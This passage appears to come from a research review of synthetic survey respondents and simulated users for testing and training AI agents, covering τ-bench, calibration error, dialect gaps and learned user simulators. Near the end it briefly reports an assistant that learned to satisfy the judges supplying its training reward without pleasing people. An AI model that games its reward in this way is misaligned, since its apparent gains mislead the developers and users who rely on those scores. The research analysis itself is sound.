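Synthetic answers can match the real percentages on every question and still misstate how many people hold two views at once. Suppose half of a retailer's customers would let an agent issue refunds and half would let it read their order history, and the synthetic customers match both figures. If 30% of real customers accept both but 45% of synthetic ones do, a survey report that listed the two questions separately would contain no error. But a feature that requires both permissions would attract a third fewer customers than expected from the synthetic data.

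Argyle and co-authors reported that answers to different questions were linked about as strongly in GPT-3's sample as in the human one. Later work has been less favourable. Barrie and Cerina found that synthetic respondents' beliefs are too consistent, meaning that one opinion predicts the others better than it does among people. Many people favour both lower taxes and more public spending, or agree with their party on immigration but not on health care. Synthetic respondents may be more consistent partly because language models get much of their knowledge of politics from text by people with unusually organised opinions, such as columnists and activists.

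Overconsistent beliefs are a problem for anyone who uses synthetic data to sort customers into types or find out what drives a choice. A researcher using synthetic ratings like those Bisbee and colleagues collected could get the average warmth toward a group right but be wrong about who feels warmly toward it.

Synthetic respondents can also have beliefs that are less consistent than real people's. If THESEUS drew each political trait separately, its agents would have had this problem before the language model answered any questions. Randomizing traits can therefore avoid overconsistency, but it doesn't produce realistic people.

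### Individual answers

A digital twin is harder to get right than an ordinary persona because it should give the same answers as one particular person. The best-known favourable result comes from Park and co-authors (2024), who recorded two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model. The model then answered questions as that person from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. It matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

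This score is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The agents matched about 69% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched about 81% of their own when asked again two weeks later. Dividing by consistency is reasonable because we can't expect a model to predict an answer that the person would change in that time. Agents built from demographics alone scored 71% on the same scale, so the interviews added information.

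Peng and colleagues used written answers instead of interviews. Each participant had spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. GPT-4.1 received all the answers and then took part in 19 studies as that person. Many of these studies were new or unpublished, whereas earlier research on digital twins had relied mainly on published surveys and experiments, which may have been in the training data.

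The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.817 for people who answered again. Accuracy here is

1 − (average absolute difference between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale)

An answer that is wrong but close therefore still gets most of the credit. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5, someone who always answers 3 will be off by 1.2 points on average, out of a range of 4, and will score 0.70 without knowing anything about the respondents. In the studies, random answers scored 0.629.

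How close the twins appear to people depends on the baseline. They reached 92% of human consistency, but random answers reached 77%. Measured from random guessing to human consistency, the twins covered about 63% of the distance. Personas with only 14 demographic facts did about as well on this measure, and the full twins' small advantage was not statistically significant.

The 500 answers did help the twins distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the participants' answers on each outcome. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and averaged about 0.2; it was lower for demographic personas. On a measure of people's sense of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographics to 0.56 with the full data, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Most people answered that question similarly, so nearly any guess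 was close, but the full twins were much better at predicting who would score higher.

A correlation of 0.2 is weak, accounting for only about 4% of the variation between people. But researchers would have to run the actual study on about 180 people before XGBoost, a standard prediction program, could match it. Twins might therefore be useful to a company that needs a rough ordering of customers before any study has taken place, though it should not treat a twin's answer as a particular customer's own.

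The correlations in the interview study were higher, but Park and co-authors correlated each person's answers with the agent's across questions, whereas Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for one question at a time. Suppose nearly all customers agree that shops should honour refunds and disagree that shops should sell customers' addresses. An agent that has learned only this will give every customer the same answers, so its answers will correlate highly with nearly every customer's across questions, but not at all across customers on either question.

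The twins also did no better than demographic personas at estimating the average answer. The twins' average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 125 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate on social and personality questions than on politics, and more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views. Ratto found a similar pattern for groups, so collecting 500 answers from each person does not seem to remove these differences between people.

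Longer descriptions may not be worth the extra length either. In Peng and colleagues' study, a summary one-tenth as long as the complete record did about as well on all four measures. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the detail.

### Changes to the prompt or the model

Two teams can give a language model the same facts about the same people and get different results. Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt's wording altered the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Changing only the order of a person's traits in the prompt can move overall percentages by ten points or more. Question wording also affects surveys of people, but the order in which a researcher records respondents' traits does not change their answers.

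Giving the model more information does not reliably make its answers more accurate. For its second experiment, reported in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight switched to GPT-5, had it reason step by step, and added each person's voting record and opinion on tariffs. These changes helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the model's estimate of opinion on immigration was off by 11.3 points. For THESEUS, step-by-step reasoning lowered the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the agents treated the national picture in the news summary as an instruction and all shifted their answers toward it.

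When Morris and colleagues combined GPT with Claude, the overall error hardly changed, probably because the two models shared the same biases. Ratto found that three models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Averaging may help a little in that case, but a developer who uses only one model can reach a different conclusion about a group depending on which model they choose.

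Some of the accuracy also comes from the people who write the prompt. Verasight, an experienced polling company, told the model to assign "don't know" a probability of 2–5% on presidential approval and 18–35% on obscure policies. These figures are sensible, but a developer asking about a new product, with no earlier surveys to consult, would have to guess such figures.

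## Simulated users as test partners for AI agents

A simulated customer who explains too much in the first message can change the outcome of the whole conversation, because each message affects what the agent does next, whereas an inaccurate synthetic respondent in a survey spoils only its own answers. Most of the evidence on how much such errors matter comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retailer could run its own agent on similar tasks.

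### One run of τ-bench

A single run goes like this:

1. The user simulator receives an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should mention both requests together. If only one is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but wants to know both amounts. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and "very brief".
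2. The simulator writes her first message. The agent replies or uses a tool, for example to look up an order. The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its use of tools.
3. The agent checks the shop's policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. It explains this and asks Mei what she wants to do.
4. When the simulator judges that the conversation is over, it sends a stop signal.
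5. A program compares the order database with the only correct final state, and searches the agent's messages for facts that it had to tell the customer. The agent passes if its only change was to return the bottle to the right credit card and its messages contain both 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it scores zero.

The simulator can affect the result at every step except the last. Suppose it asks only about the exchange, confirms it, and then brings up the water bottle. The policy now rules out the return, so the agent fails even though it did what the customer asked. The simulator can also give a wrong detail, agree to something its instruction forbids, or stop before the agent has stated both amounts.

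Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until each allowed only one outcome, running every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. Having only one outcome makes automatic scoring possible, but it leaves out customers who haven't decided what they want.

They also measured consistency, the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of several runs of the same task. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single retail runs, but its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task was only about 25%. The same model played the customer in all eight runs. Real customers vary more, so an agent would probably be less consistent with them.

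### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulator with people. They recruited 451 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the customers in the same tasks. Twenty-seven were general assistant models instructed to act as a user (role-playing simulators), and four had extra training to behave like users or like people in general.

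The models wrote very differently from the participants. Three words or fewer made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 29% of the participants' messages, and 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15% of the participants'. When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, and the participant took eight.

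The researchers combined such differences into an index from 0 to 100 with six equally weighted parts. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles uncertainty and questions, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. Each is an average over several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

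100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o therefore scores 100 × 2 × 1 / (1 + 29), or about 7, on short messages and 48 on politeness. Most of the features are averages, so a simulator whose customers were all moderately polite could score well even though real customers range from very polite to rude.

The fifth part compares ratings of the agent from a survey after each conversation. The last part uses the calibration error, which is the average absolute difference between success rates with simulated and with human users, across levels of task difficulty:

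calibration error = Σ_i w_i |h_i − s_i|

Here h_i is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, s_i is its success rate with simulated users, and w_i is the share of tasks or conversations at that level. If a simulator overstates the success rate by 10 points on the easier half of the tasks and understates it by 10 points on the harder half, the overall success rate is right but the calibration error is 10 points.

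Comparing the three groups of participants with one another gives a realistic ceiling for the index:

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 8.1 points | 11.9 points | 9.6 points |
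| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. Of the 16.7-point gap between it and people on the index, about 7 points come from communication style, nearly 4 from ratings, and less than 1 from calibration error. A developer who wants to know how often the agent will succeed should therefore check calibration error separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like the participants and scored only 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. Bernard and Balog saw a similar mismatch with their simple simulators.

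More capable models were not reliably better at acting as customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It did worse with the four specially trained models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of these models sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

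Simulators also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey about the participants' own conversations, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%, but it rated task completion slightly lower than the participants did.

Participants also disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be partly successful at best. Neither judgement is definitive, because a participant may not notice that the agent refunded the wrong card, and the check fails any outcome other than the one approved, even if the customer would have been happy with it. But "success" in both τ-bench studies means passing the check, whether or not the customer would be satisfied.

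### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether one simulator can represent different groups of customers. They first ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models in turn as the customer. Averaged over three runs, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking in between. The difference of nearly 9 points is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the test and may have seen the tasks in training, but whatever the cause of the difference, a developer who uses one simulator will measure a success rate that depends on which one they picked.

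The researchers chose 18 tasks for the comparison with people. To measure difficulty, they ran the test five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. They removed names and personality cues from the instructions. Each participant did four tasks, and most groups had about 40 people.

| Group | Agent's success | Calibration error |
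|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
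| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The gap between the dialects was statistically significant and grew with age, reaching almost 19 points among people over 55, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The differences between countries were not significant. Small groups also tend to have larger calibration errors by chance, so the fair comparison for the Kenyan participants is with the 13.0 points for young speakers of Standard American English.

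The choice of tasks fixes the overall simulated success rate at 50%, because the six levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 100%. That rate was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but nearly 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The retailer's simulated test would therefore have looked accurate when checked against its existing customers, despite being wrong for the customers it was missing.

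The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English.

### How far to trust these comparisons

The calibration errors in the table overstate the simulator's error, because five runs measure a task's difficulty poorly. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs and landing in the "0%" level. When people then try it, the agent does better than 0%, and the simulator looks too pessimistic. The opposite happens at the top level, and both effects are examples of regression to the mean.

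Suppose the simulator is perfect, so that the agent has the same true success rate on each task with simulated customers as with people, and these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The tasks in the six levels then have average true rates of 14, 29, 43, 57, 71 and 86%, instead of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Even a perfect simulator would therefore have a calibration error of 8.6 points, which is most of the 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English.

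Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard, because the agent's success rate with Americans was 30.8% on tasks in the lowest level. Regression to the mean could explain about half of that. It doesn't explain the fourth level, where the agent's success rate was 60% with simulated users and 39.0% with Americans. However, each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could change a level's rate a lot.

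The same noise affects their test of prompting. They told the simulator to use fewer polite expressions, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that small changes to a prompt matter. Under the assumption above, rerunning the same prompt would also be expected to move about 11 tasks.

Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem. They set each task's difficulty from its average success rate across all the simulators, and their comparison between groups of people shows how much error to expect from chance. Most of their simulators had calibration errors of 8 to 14 points, compared with 8.1 for people, so the simulators themselves add a modest amount of error.

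Another weakness is that the "real users" in both studies were paid people playing scripted customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some participants misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Real customers have no script to misread, so the agent might do better with them than with these participants. But they also have their own money at stake and may be vaguer, angrier or quicker to leave, which would make the agent do worse. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

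In the larger study, GPT-5 screened the conversations and removed those in which participants played their part badly or seemed careless. A researcher who checked 51 of its decisions would have accepted 40 of the conversations, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of those 40. Such a filter may remove some of the uncooperative customers that the study was meant to capture.

The dialect comparison is also limited because all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were White. The statistical model adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but the groups may have differed in other ways, including how easily they could follow a script written in the standard dialect.

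The agents are also old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and GPT-5.2 is several versions behind OpenAI's current models. A stronger agent might cope better with a customer who types two words at a time. Zhou and colleagues switched the agent to Gemini 3.1 Pro for five of the simulators and found that their ranking stayed largely the same, but didn't collect new conversations with people.

The differences in writing hold despite these limitations. Simulated customers used polite expressions about twice as often as people in one study and, with GPT-4o as the customer, about three times as often in the other. The difference in short messages, 1% versus 29%, is also far too large to be noise. The effect of choosing a different simulator holds too. The main result about dialect also holds, because the 11-point gap in success comes entirely from conversations with people and does not depend on the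 difficulty levels. Given that gap, a simulator that produces one success rate can't be right for both groups.

It is less certain that simulators make agents look better than they are. This was true of most models in the larger study, but GPT-4o's overall figure was about right for speakers of Standard American English, so the retailer can't correct its simulated scores by subtracting a standard amount.

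### Simulated patients

The error can be much larger when success depends on what the user does with the agent's advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and co-authors (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to decide what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

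When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the language models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The researchers then had language models play the patients, with instructions to use everyday language and keep their messages fairly short. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, which was closer to the participants' rate than the direct test result but still much too high.

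People often left out important symptoms. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their answer. A language model playing a patient rarely makes that second mistake, because it reads the advice about as well as the chatbot wrote it. Misunderstood advice matters less in τ-bench, because the agent changes the database itself. A retailer whose agent explains to customers how to return a parcel is closer to the medical case, because the customers have to act on the advice themselves.

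These participants were also acting out scenarios and did not have the symptoms themselves. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the participants chose their own final answers, so their failures came from trouble understanding and using the advice, not from straying from a script about what to ask for.

### Telling the simulator to be more realistic

The simplest remedy is to describe real customers in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and frustration did not increase. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

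Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a likely reason in *RealUserSim*. Models exaggerate short character notes, and each does so differently. When told that the customer is "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o said it was upset. When the researchers removed such notes from τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent's average success rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. Invented moods like Mei Davis's had therefore made the test harder, but not necessarily more realistic.

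As an alternative, they took behaviour from real people, writing 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation. Where possible, each command comes with examples from the real person's messages, which show the model how far to take the habit.

To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o simulate the users in 600 real conversations, both with and without profiles. GPT-4o also judged whether each simulated user matched the real one on five aspects, such as patience and writing style. The overall match rate was 24.2% without profiles and 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched in 93% of cases either way. On the other four aspects, the profiles raised the average match rate from about 7% to 33%, so the judge still found a mismatch about two-thirds of the time.

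On τ-bench, adding profiles lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Neither average is clearly different from zero, because results varied widely across the six simulators, from a rise of 5.7 points to a fall of 15.5 on retail tasks. According to Zhu and colleagues, the simulator behind the largest fall ignores the instructions that contain the profile. If so, the profile is unlikely to have caused that fall. They did not run these tasks with human customers, so the lower scores show that the test became harder but not whether it became more accurate. In one failed run, a hesitant persona agreed to a cancellation that its script told it to refuse, which was the simulated customer's error rather than the agent's.

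The profiles cover only people who appear in WildChat, and 38 belong to users aged 55 or over, the age group in which Seshadri and colleagues found the largest dialect gap. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a method that learns a continuous range of user types from conversations and can generate new types. Whether a new type resembles an unobserved group still depends on what the original conversations contained.

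*SimulatorArena* (Dou and co-authors, 2025) checks simulators against people's judgements of assistants. It contains 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or a piece of writing. Ratings from simulators with profiles of the user's background and message style had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings on both tasks. Such simulators can separate strong assistants from weak ones, but could easily misrank similar ones.

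### Testing simulators with a bad agent

A simulator can imitate ordinary conversations well and still react unrealistically to an agent worse than any in the data it was built from. This is a problem because developers use simulators to find bad agents. Google Research's *ConvApparel* is a set of conversations about clothes shopping in which participants were randomly assigned to a helpful agent or a deliberately unhelpful one. Researchers can build a simulator from the conversations with the helpful agent, then check whether it expresses as much annoyance with the unhelpful one as people did.

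All the simulators that Google Research tested differed noticeably from people, but those built from the recorded conversations adapted more realistically to the unfamiliar agent than one that had only a prompt. This is encouraging for a retailer that plans to test a new agent on simulators built from its old chats. However, the participants in both groups were doing the same kind of shopping, so the test did not cover a change in customers.

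One flaw of prompted user simulators is that they tend to be too patient. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat users averaged 4.3 turns per conversation, while three kinds of prompted simulator averaged between 6.5 and 8.6. A fourth averaged 4.5, but only because its prompt limited the length. A simulated user who talks for twice as long gives the agent more chances to recover from a mistake.

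### Simulators trained on real users

A learned simulator gets its habits from training on real users' messages instead of from a prompt. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained one on human conversations, including some in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. It then rewarded the simulator for showing 13 realistic behaviours at suitable moments, such as adding requirements late or leaving a deciding preference unstated. In 2,155 annotated conversations, unspoken preferences made up about 41% of the difficult behaviour. Prompted assistant models have difficulty imitating this because they tend to state everything they have been told.

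The larger version of the simulator scored 94.0 on the comparison that *RealUserSim* introduced, while Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. Most of the simulator's advantage was in how it spread information over the conversation and paced its messages, the habits most likely to affect whether an agent succeeds.

Phan and colleagues also compared GPT-5.5's success rates as the agent on τ-bench. It succeeded 82.4 to 84.4% of the time when current assistant models played the customer, about 20 points above the 63.6% they report with real users. With every learned simulator they tested, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. With basic Qwen models that lacked this training, it was 15 or 16 points below that rate.

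The human figure needs checking because it is identical to the one that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If it comes from those conversations, the comparison uses GPT-5.2 with people but GPT-5.5 with simulators, and some of the 20 points may reflect that GPT-5.5 is better. If GPT-5.5 would succeed with 75% of people, for example, the assistant models would be only 7 to 9 points too high, and a learned simulator that seemed accurate at 64% would be 11 points too low. The ranking of the simulators could change, and only new conversations between people and GPT-5.5 would show whether it does.

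## Training assistants against simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant against several simulators and asked people which version they preferred. Until then, researchers had largely guessed how much an assistant gains from practising with more realistic simulated users.

### The training loop

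Their procedure is typical:

1. A program picks a user goal, such as making a text more concise. A language model has written these goals by summarising what real users in WildChat wanted. The simulator receives the goal, but the assistant doesn't.
2. The simulator and the assistant converse until the simulator ends the conversation or has had five turns.
3. Two judge models, which know the goal, read the conversation and score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of their scores is the reward.
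4. The program runs five conversations from the same starting point and compares their rewards. Reinforcement learning then makes the replies from the better conversations more likely and those from the worse ones less likely.

If the five conversations score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, for example, training makes the assistant more likely to give the replies it gave in the last two and less likely to give those in the first two. One training run takes about 100,000 conversations and three days on eight high-end graphics processors. Suh and colleagues paid people $10 for a session with one conversation, so a run with people would cost about a million dollars.

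*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, scores each reply by its consequences. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the system simulates a few turns beyond each reply before scoring it. A clarifying question looks unhelpful by itself but gets a high reward if it leads to a better document two turns later. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. A role-playing simulator can therefore be good enough for training an assistant that people like better.

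### The user as the assistant's environment

A user simulator does the same job for an assistant as a physics simulator does for a robot. It produces the user's response to each of the assistant's replies, just as a physics simulator computes how a box moves when a robot arm pushes it.

Role-playing simulators make a poor training environment mainly because they are predictable. The agent practises the same few situations thousands of times, such as a simulated customer opening with their order number, and its reward never depends on how it would handle anything else.

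In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured this predictability in simulated users. To reduce it, they trained a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the chatbot's, given a short summary of the user's goal. The model also learned when users end a conversation. On a measure of variety in the wording of opening messages, real users scored 94.0%, UserLM-8b 94.6% and GPT-4o 74.4%. Conversations about the same kinds of task ranged from 2.1 to 6.7 turns with UserLM-8b as the user, but only from 4.0 to 5.4 with GPT-4o.

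When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, an assistant's score on mathematics and programming tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, which is plausible, but they did not run the tasks with people. UserLM-8b conveyed only about three-quarters of the details in each task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, so its omissions may have caused some of the failures.

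Errors in a simulated user's behaviour also build up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that for any assistant

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σ_i (H − i) δ_i, for i from 0 to H − 1

Here J is the expected total reward with real or simulated users, H is the number of turns, and R_max is the maximum reward per turn. δ_i measures how much the simulator's message probabilities differ from a real user's at turn i, from 0 (identical) to 2 (no message in common). Early errors have more weight because they affect every later turn.

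Suppose the simulator differs from real users on 5% of its messages at every turn, so that δ is 0.1, and each turn can earn one point. The simulated reward can be wrong by up to 1.5 points out of 5 over five turns, and by up to 5.5 out of 10 over ten turns. Actual errors may be much smaller.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, training a small assistant against an ordinary role-playing simulator made it worse at editing documents. Its score for similarity to the target text fell from 32.2 to 26.1, although its accuracy in mathematics rose from 82.3% to 89.3%. They attribute the worse editing to the simulator's habit of accepting bad edits. Training against a fine-tuned simulator gave scores of 34.6 and 91.5%. They describe this simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but it was trained on conversations in which a larger language model played the user, and no people took part. The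 experiment shows that training against a bad simulator can be worse than no training, but it does not show that a more human simulator is better.

### An experiment that changes only the simulator

Suh and colleagues tested simulators based on real people's behaviour. Every simulator in their main comparison used Qwen2.5-14B, and every assistant began as Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. The judges and their scoring instructions also stayed the same.

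The basic role-playing simulator wrote all of the user's messages, using a prompt from CollabLLM. A second version started from a real user's opening message and role-played the rest. A third did the same but also had a persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The learned simulator, fine-tuned on WildChat, also started from a real opening message.

They first tested the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat conversations that they had kept out of training. Each request comes with a checklist of about 11 things a good reply should do. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none of which had served as judges in training, decided by majority vote which items each reply satisfied. An assistant wins on a request if it satisfies more items than its rival, and a tie counts as half a win.

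| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Basic role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing with real opening messages and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned, with real opening messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Then 283 people tried the assistants. Each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair:

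| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Learned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Learned against basic role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the basic role-playing simulator made no difference that people could detect, but training it with the learned simulator gave a modest improvement. Participants often described the replies of the assistant trained with the learned simulator as more personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long.

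Learned behaviour may not explain all of the improvement in the study with people, because the learned simulator also had real opening messages, which the basic role-playing simulator lacked. On WildBench, adding real openings to the role-playing simulator closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two. People never compared the assistant trained against the learned simulator with those trained against the stronger role-playing versions, so its advantage over them might be smaller than 57%.

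Writing is also where the learned simulator helped most. On WildBench, it beat basic role-playing by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming. An agent that must issue refunds accurately may benefit less than one that helps people write.

Role-playing helped in the CollabLLM study but not in this one, even though Suh and colleagues reused its prompt and followed its study design. For CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues trained a larger assistant, used a different model as the user, and rewarded task success and brevity as well as the judge's opinion. Any of these could explain the different results, so the later experiment does not show that training against role-playing simulators is always useless.

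### Personas and larger simulators

Personas are meant to make simulated users more varied, much as domain randomization varies friction and lighting for robots. Suh and colleagues credit them with part of the improvement in the role-playing simulators, but the evidence is weak. The assistant trained with personas and real openings won 51.0% (± 2.8 points) of comparisons against the one trained with real openings alone. It lost 58.5% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the learned simulator. A few written descriptions of impatience or bad typing apparently add less variety than training a simulator on real messages.

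Using a larger model to role-play users didn't help much. Replacing Qwen2.5-14B with the newer Qwen3-32B raised checklist satisfaction from 57.7% to 59.2%, but the gain was not significant. With learned simulators, satisfaction rose from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion, though only the increase at 32 billion clearly exceeded chance. A larger model can learn to predict real users' messages more accurately, but one that is only prompted may use its extra ability to write more fluently, which doesn't make it more like a user.

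### Testing an assistant on an unfamiliar simulator

Researchers can check whether an assistant has merely adapted to one simulator's quirks by testing it with a simulator that it never met in training. Suh and colleagues did so for every combination, with the training judges' scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-playing | Trained with personas | Trained with learned simulator |
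|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Learned from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All three trained assistants look equally good when tested with the basic role-playing simulator, but when tested with the learned simulator, the assistant trained on basic role-playing scores almost 10 points below the best. The assistant trained with the learned simulator has the highest score in every row, including those for simulators not used in its training.

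Suh and colleagues also examined how conversation length affected the gap between the assistant trained with the learned simulator and the one trained on role-playing with real openings. The gap widened at later turns when the learned simulator played the user, but stayed roughly the same when the role-playing simulator did. A developer who tested only with role-playing would therefore have missed this weakness in longer conversations.

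Cross-simulator testing takes few resources, and here it ranked the assistants in the same order as people did. It is much less reliable for measuring improvement. Training with a basic role-playing simulator raised an assistant's score by 20 points when tested with that simulator and by 12 points with the learned one, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. One likely reason is that the judges scoring these tests had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant had learned to give responses they scored highly. Testing with a different simulated user doesn't reveal this problem if the judges stay the same.

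### Users from 2023 and 2024

The learned simulator reflects the habits of people who talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. People may write differently to a later chatbot that understands them better, or ask it for things nobody would have tried in 2023.

This is why Suh and colleagues built the second learned simulator, in the last row of the table. They trained it on 224,501 later WildChat conversations, after removing any that also appeared in the earlier collection. About 90% of the later collection involved GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. They used this simulator only for testing. The assistant trained with the older simulator still scored highest of those in the table, with 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up.

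The advantage therefore holds when the period and chatbot change. But both simulators come from the same public English-language collection and the same training method, so the test provides little evidence about a different group of users. The 283 participants provide better evidence because the researchers recruited them elsewhere and in 2026, although the participants tried only writing tasks.

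A learned simulator needs users' messages but no labels, so the retailer could train one on unlabelled AAVE chats if it has any. Without them, the simulator would reproduce the habits of the retailer's other customers, and adding "speaks AAVE" to the prompt would rely on the same guesswork as role-playing.

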